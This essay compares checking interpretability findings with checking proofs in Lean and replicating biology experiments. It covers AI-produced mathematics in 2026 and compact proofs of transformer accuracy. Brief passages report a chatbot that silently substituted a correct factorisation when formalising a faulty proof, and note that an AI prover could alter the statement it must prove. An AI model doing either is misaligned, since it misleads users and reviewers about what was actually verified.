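# Whether interpretability findings can be checked like mathematics or like experimental biology

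## What interpretability claims say, and what it takes to check one

Interpretability research explains how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Its results are claims about the inside of a network, such as that one part responds to curves in an image or that another copies a name from earlier in a sentence. A finding is such a claim together with the evidence for it.

Researchers usually check interpretability findings much as biologists study a cell, by running experiments, varying the conditions and arguing about what the results mean. But a neural network is a mathematical object, and anyone who has a copy knows every number in it and can repeat any of its calculations, so it seems that statements about it should be checkable the way theorems are. How far each kind of checking can go affects how much trust a single finding deserves. It also affects how fast the field can move,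 because AI systems can now plan and write up such experiments with little human help, and somebody has to tell their good findings from their bad ones.

### The parts of a network and the ways to test them

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers (the weights), adds up the products, applies a simple function and passes the results on. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a large body of data. The weights stay fixed after that. The numbers that the layers compute are called activations, and they change with every input.

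A language model is a network that takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all language models are transformers, in which attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. At each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it, then mixes information from them in those proportions. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token much of the weight. Pythia-160M, a small model published for scientific use by the research group EleutherAI, has about 160 million parameters and 144 heads, twelve in each of twelve layers. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 2.6 is the seventh head in the third layer.

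A feature is a property of the input that a researcher claims the network represents in its activations. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, described neurons in an image classifier that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron to its own orientation. Other neurons responded to unrelated things, one of them to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The team attributed this to the network spreading some features over many neurons, presumably to fit in more features than it has neurons. A common remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a list of activations as a sum of a few patterns chosen from thousands. Researchers hope that each pattern will match one feature.

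A circuit is a subset of a network's components that carries out, or is claimed to carry out, a particular behaviour. One much-studied behaviour is completing the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In Pythia-160M, the circuit for this task has 14 heads. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) lists them in seven groups, following a 2024 analysis by Tigges and colleagues.

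Attention weights show where a head takes its information from, but not whether that information affects the output, so researchers test this by intervening on the model. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution or replace it with a fixed value, and see how the output changes. Activation patching is more selective. Researchers run the model on the sentence above and on a second version in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer becomes "John". They then rerun the first sentence with one head's activation replaced by its value from the second. If the probability of "Mary" falls, the head was contributing to that answer. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous, as Haklay and colleagues warn in the instructions for their software, because the head may have no influence on this prediction or may have received the same relevant information from both sentences.

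### A natural science with mathematical objects

In 2020 Olah and colleagues wrote that interpretability researchers did not agree on how to evaluate their work. Some wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies. They proposed studying a neural network as biologists study an organism, by making empirical, falsifiable claims about it. For instance, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

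In the same passage, the team added that "for small enough circuits, statements about their behavior become questions of mathematical reasoning". They acknowledged that such statements are narrow in scope, since a statement about a handful of neurons covers much less than one about what the whole model does. They expected that with enough effort one could break the large statements down into small ones, but the essay does not do this for any model.

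The researchers who studied the curve neurons gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Some arguments come from visual neuroscience. The neurons fire for both photographs of curves and artificial curves, and when the team rotated an image, one neuron stopped firing as the neuron for the next orientation started. Other arguments use the network's weights. The team could read a method for detecting curves from the weights, and when they set weights by hand to follow that method, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. Most biologists would be content with this kind of evidence, but it is not a mathematical proof, because the team still could not rule out some rare other stimulus that makes the neurons fire.

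Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define interpretability as a natural science whose objects are artificial (people made them) and formal (they are abstract structures). Unlike a physicist, who uses mathematics to describe what she observes, an interpretability researcher makes observations to understand an object that is itself mathematical. These observations are exact, and the researcher can intervene on any part of the network, but she doesn't know which variables matter. A network's features aren't listed in its weights, so researchers have to posit them, as physicists once posited subatomic particles, and then find out whether they were right.

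Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two senses of faithfulness, the match between an explanation and the network it explains. An explanation is faithful in the weaker sense if it gives the same outputs as the network, and in the stronger sense if its steps also match the network's internal steps. Comparing outputs cannot establish the stronger sense, because different procedures can give the same outputs.

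Kästner and Crook (2024) take the biological comparison furthest in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. They argue that the best way to study a sufficiently complex AI system is the way biologists study organisms, by looking for patterns, breaking the system into functional parts, and locating and manipulating those parts. They concede that this takes more time and labour than the usual methods for explaining single decisions, but they favour it partly because nobody can test a system on every input. Their example is CLIP, an image model that mistook an apple for a phone when somebody stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this problem. Researchers explained it by studying the model's internals, where they found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

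These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Olah and colleagues' remark about mathematics concerns small circuits, Kästner and Crook's remark about biology concerns complex systems, and a single language model contains both. It is still an open question how large claims can get before mathematical reasoning can no longer check them, and whether any of the claims it can check are worth knowing.

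### Whether checking is easier than finding

The generation–verification asymmetry is the difference in effort between producing a result and checking that it is right. People usually expect checking to be easier. Solving a set of equations takes longer than plugging in the solution, and writing a paper takes longer than reviewing it. If the same held for interpretability, a few careful people could supervise many machine-made findings.

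John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment theory, argued against this expectation in a post titled *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He argued that the intuition comes from NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so it shows only that verification is easier than generation when verification is easy. Outside that class, verification can be harder than generation. For example, it is trivial to write a computer program that halts, but no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

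Readers objected to the example in the comments. One compared it to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can meet the request with a twelve-inch pile, and only a pile of something like 6.0000001 inches would need precise instruments to check. The checker can reject such a pile and ask for a taller one, just as they can reject a program if it is unclear whether it halts. Another reader pointed out that the producer can supply a proof with the program, and that the checker can refuse any pair whose proof is too hard to follow. Another example in the thread supports this point. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recognising that the product has exactly two prime factors is very hard unless the producer also supplies the factors.

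The defence of the post was that checking becomes hard when the checker has to cover all possible inputs, and harder still when an adversary looks for an input that will fool it. On this view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake, and it is easier to write secure software than to verify that it is secure. The other side granted the point about software but answered that a correct report of a particular security flaw is usually easy to confirm. Another reader replied that confirming reported flaws never shows that none are left.

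I think of these as claims with different quantifiers, one might say; the logic is simple enough.

One input is enough to show that a rule sometimes fails, but showing that it never fails requires either testing every input or a proof. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts, far too many to test by running the model. A proof could in principle cover them all. Compact proofs are based on this idea, and use an explanation of the network to avoid testing every input.

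The advice to send hard cases back applies only partly to interpretability. Someone who wants a program that halts loses little by insisting on one that plainly does, because there are plenty of them. A researcher can reject an explanation and ask for one with better evidence, but still has to explain the same network, in which training has already fixed how a given attention head behaves. If the true account of that head is long and untidy, demanding an easily checked account may well produce a false one.

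### Four measures of a check

A check can be judged by how much computing and human time it takes and by how often it errs. The computing and time are most informative when compared with what it took to produce the finding. The most important error rate is the false-acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong findings that the check accepts. A checker that never accepts a false claim is called sound. Proof-checking aims for soundness, while an experiment can only make false acceptance rare.

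Checks also differ in whether they hold for all inputs or only for a sample, and results from a sample of news articles are little evidence about computer code. Finally, the published claim may be broader than the claim that was checked. This gap is easy to overlook because the check can be quick, accurate and complete for the narrower claim.

### One attention head, four claims

Head 2.6 of Pythia-160M shows how these measures change as a claim grows. Here are four things that one might say about it:

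1. In the sentence about Mary and John, at the token "went", head 2.6 gives its largest weight to the token just before, "John".
2. Across many texts, the previous token gets the head's largest weight in a certain share of cases.
3. Head 2.6 is a previous-token head.
4. Previous-token heads play the same part across language models.

A claim about one sentence can be checked almost like arithmetic, by running the model once on a laptop and printing the attention weights. Haklay and colleagues give readings of this sort for head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model. In one sentence where Gregory is the giver, the head puts a weight of 0.81 on "Joseph". Checking such a reading means repeating the calculation that produced it, and mistakes come from bugs, such as counting layers from one instead of zero. The check is complete because the claim covers only one input, but for the same reason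 the reading is almost no evidence of what the head is for.

For the claim about many texts, Haklay and colleagues took 150 examples from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and found that the previous token received the highest attention in 42% of cases. Checking this still takes little computing, but the result now has sampling error. If we treat the 150 examples as independent, the standard error is √(0.42 × 0.58 / 150), or about 4 percentage points, and the share for text of this kind plausibly lies between 34% and 50%. About 9,400 examples would narrow that range to one point either way, and a model this small could process them easily.

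The choice of statistic is more troublesome than the sampling. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, uses the average weight on the previous token instead:

R = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n,

where n is the number of tokens in the sentence and A(i, i − 1) is the weight that the head gives, at token i, to the token before it. Suppose a head always puts 0.40 on the previous token and 0.45 on some other one. It scores 0.40 on Trott's measure and zero on a count of highest weights. Neither number is wrong. Once people have agreed on a definition and a body of text, a rerun settles the matter, and until then they may be arguing about different quantities.

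The label "previous-token head" raises a different kind of difficulty. Haklay and colleagues, following the 2024 analysis, describe the head as copying information from each token to the next. In the example sentence, it copies information about the first "John" to "went", which lets later heads, known as induction heads, detect that "John" has appeared before. The label therefore covers where the head attends, what it copies and what other heads do with the copy, but the 42% is evidence only about where it attends.

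Measuring how often head 2.6 attends most to the previous token does not settle whether it is a previous-token head. It does so less than half the time, but clearly more often than the roughly 4% expected if its top token were random in a text of a hundred tokens. Haklay and colleagues, whose AI research agent had also failed to find a consistent previous-token pattern, question whether the head deserves its name. The label is a generalisation that allows exceptions, like "birds fly", but nobody has set a threshold for how many exceptions would refute it.

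Both sides could also be right, because the label comes from a study of one task. Perhaps the head reliably attends to the previous token after a name, where the task needs it, and does something else in ordinary prose. The label would then be correct for the head's role in that circuit but misleading as a description of the head. A statistic over the Pile cannot distinguish this from a plain mistake. Patching at the token after the name and measuring the effect on the induction heads would come closer. These tests still take little computer time, but most of the work now needs an expert, who has to design them, choose the comparison sentences and judge whether a rival account would have predicted the same results (the problem of identifiability). No one knows the error rate, because there is no established correct description of head 2.6 to check against.

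Checking the claim about language models in general also requires deciding what counts as the same head in two models. The number 2.6 doesn't help, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. If a second model has the same design and training data but different random starting weights, there is no reason to expect the same function in the same place. Trott suggests comparing heads by their function, the stage of training at which they appear, their depth in the network, their relations to other parts or the geometry of their weights. Two heads can match on one of these criteria and differ on the rest.

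Trott then compared heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, using nine random starts per size and 16 stages of training. In all the models, this attention tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or some two billion tokens of text. Its growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. The layer where the heads formed was much less consistent. In the smallest models, it tended to be either layer 3 or layer 4. When Trott tried another definition of previous-token attention, the timing results held up, but those on layer position did not.

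This is good evidence that training regularly produces previous-token attention, at least within one family of models. As Trott points out, it doesn't support the claim about function, because the study measured attention and did not test what the heads contribute to predictions. The measurements ran on a 2022 Mac laptop, but they relied on 36 models that other people had already trained, each on about 300 billion tokens, and released. Most language models have no versions trained from other random starts to compare, and existing models reflect the research and commercial interests of their makers, so they are a poor sample of the models that somebody could build.

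Olah and colleagues used the term "universality" for the general hypothesis that similar features and circuits form in different models, and they admitted in 2020 that their evidence for it was anecdotal. If the hypothesis holds, researchers can apply much of what they have established about one model to the next; otherwise, they will have to check their findings again for every model that matters.

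## How mathematics and experimental biology check their results

Mathematicians seldom check every step of a proof. A journal sends it to a few experts, who read closely where they expect trouble and trust the author elsewhere, and the theorem becomes established as other people use it without running into problems. Biologists also rely on referees and later use, but a referee can't confirm from the page that the cells did what the paper reports. Somebody has to run the experiment again to confirm that. Each field also has a strict version of its check, computer-verified proofs in mathematics and organised replication projects in biology, and these give the best evidence of how much effort checking takes and how often it gives a wrong result.

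### How a computer checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Most of the recent AI work uses Lean, which has a large shared library of definitions and theorems, mathlib. Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. Checking it in Lean goes like this:

1. Somebody writes the definition and the statement. A number n is even if there is some r with n = r + r. The statement is that for all m and n, if m and n are even, then m + n is even.
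2. A person or an AI system writes the proof. Since m is even, m = a + a for some a, and likewise n = b + b. Then a + b is the number we need, because (a + a) + (b + b) = (a + b) + (a + b).
3. Lean expands the proof into one long expression that names the rule behind every step, including the regroupings that a human reader would wave through.
4. A small program, the kernel, works through the expression. It checks that every rule fits the terms at that step and that the conclusion is the statement from step 1.

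The kernel should reject a wrong expression even if the AI system that wrote the proof guessed or the software that expanded it has bugs. People still have to trust a short list of axioms and the kernel itself, which is a few thousand lines of code. Programmers have written separate kernels that can check the same expression again. Lean lets a user fill a gap in a proof with the placeholder "sorry" or assume an extra axiom, so a careful reviewer looks for both.

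An AI system could also make its task easier by changing the statement it has to prove. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) addresses this with a tool named comparator, which checks that the proof establishes the statement as written.

Wentworth's critics had this arrangement in mind when they answered that a producer can supply a proof along with a program. The kernel only follows steps that somebody else has found, so a theorem that took decades to prove can still be quick to check.

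### Whether the statement is the right one

The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches its intended meaning. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, because subtraction has to return a natural number. A theorem that contains a subtraction can therefore be true in Lean but mean something different from the same line in a textbook. People can also easily leave out a condition. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem is false if it is stated for the natural numbers without excluding zero, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

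Even careful people make such mistakes fairly often. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), a team translated 50 theorem statements by hand, reviewed the translations, and then had two AI models search them for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50. If we treat the 50 as a random sample, the underlying error rate is between 13% and 35%. In another seven cases, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem is false. Referees at the Annals, a leading mathematics journal, had missed these omissions. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had received 511 corrections for mistranslation by October 2026.

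A mistranslation that makes the statement false does limited damage, because nobody will be able to prove it, and the failed attempts will probably lead someone to recheck it. It is worse if the statement is true but weaker than intended, for instance because an extra assumption makes the proof easier. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes an AI system that translates whole research papers and may revise the statements while it works on the proofs. Four experts in mathematical optimisation compared its output with the papers and found 21 discrepancies, all in code that Lean had accepted as complete.

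Palomar, a registry of Lean proofs that opened in August 2026, also uses AI to review whether each formal statement fairly represents the informal one, though Palomar warns in its policy that this is not expert review.

Reading the statements is still much less work than reading the proofs. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), OpenAI published ten results in August 2026, each with a formal proof, in a 249-page document. Someone who only wants to know whether the ten theorems are true can read the formal statements and the definitions behind them, and skip most of the rest. Experts who read the whole document told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them, a problem Lean doesn't check for.

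Lean can't check whether a theorem is worth having either, or whether anyone learns something from its proof. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which mathematicians have signed, states that proofs give both certainty that a conclusion is true and understanding of why it is. A formal proof can provide the certainty with very little of the understanding. Aryal (2026) measured one aspect of this in *Studying proof data with proof theory*. Human authors break a proof into intermediate claims partly so that others can follow it. Aryal found that many of the intermediate claims in OpenAI's formal proofs served no purpose, and that 40% of these proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% of the proofs in mathlib.

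### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% (π/√18). Thomas Hales, working with Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof in 1998. Hales had reduced the infinitely many possible arrangements to a finite list of cases and used a computer to check them. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of notes and three gigabytes of programs and data.

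The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of twelve referees under Gábor Fejes Tóth. In 2003, after about four years, the panel reported that it was 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify the computer calculations. Robert MacPherson, the editor, wrote to Hales that the referees had run out of energy. He added that Fejes Tóth thought mathematics was becoming like experimental science, where referees can't certify an experiment and can only check the report for inconsistencies.

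The journal published the proof in 2005. By then Hales had started Flyspeck, a project to write the whole proof in the languages of two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. He guessed that this would take about 20 years of work. The team finished in August 2014, after 11 years, and the paper describing the formal proof has 22 authors. During the project, Hales and colleagues published a list of errors in the original proof, but the formal proof confirmed the theorem.

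Nearly all of the work went into writing the formal proof. The largest part of the computation, a set of inequalities, took about 5,000 processor-hours, or a few days on a cluster of a hundred processors. Anyone who doubts the result can run the computation again. But as long as formalising a hard proof took years, mathematicians had good reason to rely on referees instead.

### AI-written proofs in 2026

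AI systems have made writing formal proofs much faster. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, the company said that the model spent about 88 hours on the solution and that formalisation and verification took another 17. The formal check therefore took about a fifth as long as the discovery. Elapsed time is a poor measure of the amount of computing, however, so these hours are a poor comparison with Flyspeck's 11 years.

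When a chatbot translates an argument into Lean, a successful check may not show that the original argument was correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, begin with a school-level example. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation and returned a valid proof. Lean confirmed the theorem, but the argument the user submitted is still wrong.

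They then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with the accompanying Lean code. In one lemma, the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest theorem in the code needs m + 5, so it is a weaker result. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it differ. None of this casts doubt on the main theorem. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, in which case no machine has checked the one mathematicians are trying to read.

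Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program halts, because prose is ambiguous. Like the halting problem, this result concerns all possible cases, so experts can still compare a particular paper with its translation, as the reviewers did for *Paper2Lean*.

The Lean code is faithful to the paper only in the weaker sense that it reaches the same result. A mathematician who only needs the theorem can accept that. But in interpretability the steps are usually the finding, as they are in many proofs about networks.

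The larger test came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*).

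About 42% of the main results in the AI mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and conceded that some results without a formal proof might contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most results to be correct or fixable, but expected errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones. He was worried about the proofs that Lean had not checked.

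Errors turned up within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 more. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two depended on. It isn't clear who found the errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, whereas Infobae, citing Scientific American, reports that outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals. The 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the collection. The true share with errors is probably higher, since hardly anyone outside OpenAI can have read many of the manuscripts by then.

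Outsiders have since looked at parts of the release, though mostly for purposes other than checking it. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, used AI to search the manuscripts on 38 of the 372 problems for reusable ideas. The survey labelled the headline result as formalised for 19 of the 38, in two cases after only a partial inspection, and Xie did not compile any of the Lean code. OpenAI's catalogue of the formalisations lists their review status as "unchecked". Aryal compiled 96 of the Lean projects to measure the proofs, which gives some reassurance that the code works but doesn't establish whether the formal statements match the manuscripts.

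*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports a more direct check. OSVerify, an AI system for refereeing proofs, examined eleven OpenAI preprints, each of which claimed progress on a central problem, and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions still held after revision. Eleven preprints on famous problems are not a random sample of OpenAI's output, but the result suggests that a proof can easily contain a mistake and still reach a correct conclusion.

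The same notes describe a proof that GPT-6 Pro drafted and OpenAI's Codex reviewed. OSVerify found a major error in it. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no errors, but OSVerify then found another one that invalidated it. The three clean reviews were therefore weak evidence that the proof was correct, perhaps because similar models tend to miss the same errors.

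Results without a formal proof now take less time to find than to check. The model produces a result in the equivalent of a few hours, while some of the manuscripts run to 170 or 200 pages. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that it could take people years to validate them all. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, a mathematician writes that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

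At the end of October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. According to Hindustan Times, a committee of five physicists is withholding the proof until they are convinced it is correct, which puts them in much the same position as Hales's referees.

### Two projects that repeated biological experiments

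Biologists have no equivalent of the kernel, and the closest they come to a strict check is repeating the experiment. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, run by the Center for Open Science and Science Exchange, set out in 2013 to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. When it ended in 2021, it had completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. *Nature* put the cost at $2 million over eight years. That is $40,000 per completed experiment, although some of the money went on experiments the team had to abandon.

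Errington and colleagues reported in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (2021) that the median effect in the replications was 85% smaller than in the original papers. They judged success by several criteria, because no single one is obviously right. The replications succeeded on most criteria in 40% of cases where the original paper had reported an effect, and in 80% of cases where it had reported none.

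These papers were famous and may be unusual, since journals favor large and surprising effects. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative instead drew a random sample of Brazilian biomedical papers. It covered three common methods: a test of whether cells are alive, a measurement of gene activity, and a maze that measures anxiety in rodents. A network of 56 laboratories ran 143 replications of 56 experiments. The team reported in a 2025 preprint that between 15% and 45% of the experiments replicated, depending on the criterion, and that the original effects were on average 60% larger than those in the replications.

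Those percentages come from only 97 of the 143 replications, covering 47 experiments. An independent committee had ruled that the other 46, about a third of the total, were not valid checks, for example because a laboratory had strayed too far from the protocol.

Neither project measured a false-acceptance rate. A replication can fail because the original finding was wrong, because the replication went wrong, or because the two used cells or animals that differed in a way that mattered, and nobody has an independent record of the truth to determine which. The success rate also ranged from 15% to 45% depending on how success was defined. The label on head 2.6 raised the same difficulty. At most, the projects show that publication in a good journal is weak evidence that another laboratory will see an effect of the reported size.

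### Why confirming a biological result is slow

Part of the delay comes from waiting for cells to grow. A tumour in a mouse may take weeks to reach a measurable size. Cell lines also change as laboratories keep and share them, so two laboratories may have different cells under the same name.

Papers also leave out much of what a second laboratory needs to repeat an experiment. None of the 193 cancer experiments was described fully enough for the team to design a replication without asking the original authors. For about a third of the experiments, the authors did not reply or were no help. The team then had to reconstruct the procedure, and often had to change it once the work had begun.

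Small samples are a separate problem, because they can lead to exaggerated results even when laboratories do honest and competent work. Suppose that a drug shifts some measurement by half a standard deviation, and that a laboratory compares 10 treated mice with 10 untreated ones. The standard error of the difference is √(2/10), or about 0.45 standard deviations. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the observed difference has to exceed about 2.1 standard errors, or 0.94 standard deviations. Every significant result in the right direction will therefore be at least about 1.9 times the true effect. If journals mostly publish significant results, the published effects will shrink when other laboratories repeat the experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting the true effect, the laboratory would need about 64 mice in each group.

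Laboratories also differ in ways that nobody thinks to write down. Hines and colleagues described a case in *Sorting Out the FACS* (2014). One group in Berkeley and another in Boston were sorting cells from human breast tissue with what they believed was the same method, but kept getting different results. They found the cause only when members of both groups worked side by side. One laboratory broke up the tissue by stirring it vigorously for several hours, while the other rocked it gently for much longer.

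Most of these obstacles don't apply to neural networks, because every copy of a network is identical and running more examples is usually easy. But researchers in a field that works on computers can be just as prone to leaving out details and preferring striking results.

### AI-proposed findings at the bench

AI systems can speed up proposing biological ideas much more than testing them. In May 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, described a system named Robin. The researchers used it to look for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature, proposed helping certain retinal cells clear away debris, and suggested drugs to test. People ran the tests, and Robin analysed the data and suggested a second round of tests. The most promising candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.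 FutureHouse said the work took two and a half months, from the idea for Robin to the finished paper.

The experiments showed that the drug increases debris clearance in cells in a dish. Clinical trials are still needed to find out whether it saves anyone's sight, and they take years however quickly the earlier steps are done.

Some quick confirmations rest on older laboratory work. In February 2025 Google reported that its AI co-scientist had taken two days to propose how certain parasitic pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had spent about a decade reaching the same explanation and had unpublished experimental evidence for it. *New Scientist* then pointed out that a 2023 paper by the group, which the system had been working with, contained a central part of the answer.

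A similar dispute followed in September 2026, when Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen told *The New York Times* that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, the finding may well be sound, but it doesn't show that AI shortened the work between idea and confirmation. Measuring how much work AI saved requires knowing what information the model had been given and which experiments came after its proposal.

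### The two fields on the four measures

The table has two columns for mathematics because, on some measures, a formal proof and a referee's reading differ from each other as much as either differs from a biological replication.

| Measure | Mathematics, with a formal proof | Mathematics, with referees only | Experimental biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in computing and human time | Rerunning a proof is cheap. Writing it took 11 years for Kepler and, by OpenAI's account, 17 hours for Navier–Stokes. | About four years for Kepler, without a final verdict. Often more than it now costs an AI system to produce a proof. | About $40,000 per completed experiment in the cancer project. Often as much work as the original experiment, or more. |
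| False acceptance | Close to zero for the formal statement. The statement itself may be wrong: 11 of 50 were, after human review. | Unknown. Seven of 50 papers in a leading journal lacked an assumption that the theorem needed. | Unknown. In the cancer project, 40% of reported effects replicated; in Brazil, 15% to 45% of experiments did. |
| Cases covered | Every case that the formal statement includes. | Every case, if the proof is right. | The cells, animals and conditions in the experiment. |
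| What the published claim may add | The written argument, which can differ from the formal one, and the result's importance and originality. | Little, since referees read the claim as published, but they may not check every step. | Other laboratories, other species and patients. |

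## Turning an explanation of a network into a proof

If a task has a finite number of inputs, anyone can prove how accurate a network is by running it on all of them and recording the calculation. This proof requires no understanding of the network, but it quickly becomes too long to carry out as the number of inputs grows. A compact proof uses an explanation of how the network works to guarantee a level of accuracy with much less calculation. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee still holds, but it may be too weak to be useful.

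### A guarantee computed from the weights

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced the method. Their proofs have two parts. One is a program, C, that reads a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a general argument, Q, which shows that this number is never too high for any network of the same design:

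C(weights) ≤ accuracy of the network with those weights.

If C returns 0.95 for a network, Q and the record of that run together prove that the network is right on at least 95% of inputs. The record is nearly always much longer than Q, so the team measures proof length by counting the arithmetic operations in the run.

A program that always returns zero meets the condition, and so does one that tries every input. The explanation makes a useful program between these extremes possible. Researchers give the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out the most harmful values they could take, rather than zeros or averages. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. If the network still gives the right answer with these values, it must also do so with the real ones. If it doesn't, C counts the input as an error, even though the real network may get it right. Gaps in the explanation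 therefore lower the guarantee without making it false.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head. The team trained 151 of them from different random starts, each on about 2% of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Their average accuracy on all possible inputs was 99.92%.

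The team studied one network closely and then confirmed the main measurements on the others. At the last position, the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, almost regardless of which number comes last.

Take the input 49, 50, 49, 49. The 50 has 3.44 times the weight of each 49, so it gets 3.44 / (3.44 + 3), or 53% of the attention, and the three 49s share the other 47%. Copying a number raises its own score by about 22 points more than it raises the score of a typical other number, so 50 beats 49 by roughly (0.53 − 0.47) × 22, or a little over one point. If the other three numbers were 47s, the 50 would get 93% of the attention and the margin would be much larger. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this only matters when all four numbers are that small, which happens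 in about one input in 7,000.

This is an ordinary interpretability finding. To turn it into a proof, fix the largest number, the last number and one wrong answer. If we ignore the small effect of position, the wrong answer's score minus the right answer's has the same sign as

S = Σ exp(a(t)) × (d(t) + r), summed over the four numbers t in the input.

Here a(t) is the attention score of t, d(t) is how much copying t favours the wrong answer over the right one, and r is a small contribution that bypasses the head. The network avoids this wrong answer if S is negative.

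Each number adds its own term to S, and the terms don't affect each other. In the input 12, 31, 50, 7, either 12 or 31 has the larger term, so replacing both with that number can't lower S. If the network is right on 12, 12, 50, 7 and on 31, 31, 50, 7, it must also be right on the original input. Checking inputs with at most three different numbers is therefore enough. C also assumes the worst order for the numbers, which leaves fewer than 200,000 cases.

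Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of possible values. It guarantees an average accuracy of 95.31%, which is below the true accuracy because C counts an input as an error whenever any of the simpler inputs that stand in for it fails.

### Cheaper proofs and weaker guarantees

The team also looked for proofs that avoid checking every combination of three numbers. One shortcut relies on the head paying little attention to numbers far below the largest. C can treat these numbers as a group and assume that copying any of them does as much harm as copying the worst one.

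Another shortcut is to find the worst value of each part of the calculation separately and add up the results. This can be far too pessimistic, because the worst values may come from different inputs. Suppose one quantity is 10 in case A and 0 in case B, while another is −10 in case A and 0 in case B. Their sum is always 0, but their separate minimums add up to −10. If the second quantity depends almost entirely on the case, C can move its average for each case into the first quantity before taking the minimums. Gross and colleagues call this the mean+diff trick, and they knew where to use it because their explanation identified which quantities barely vary.

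| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
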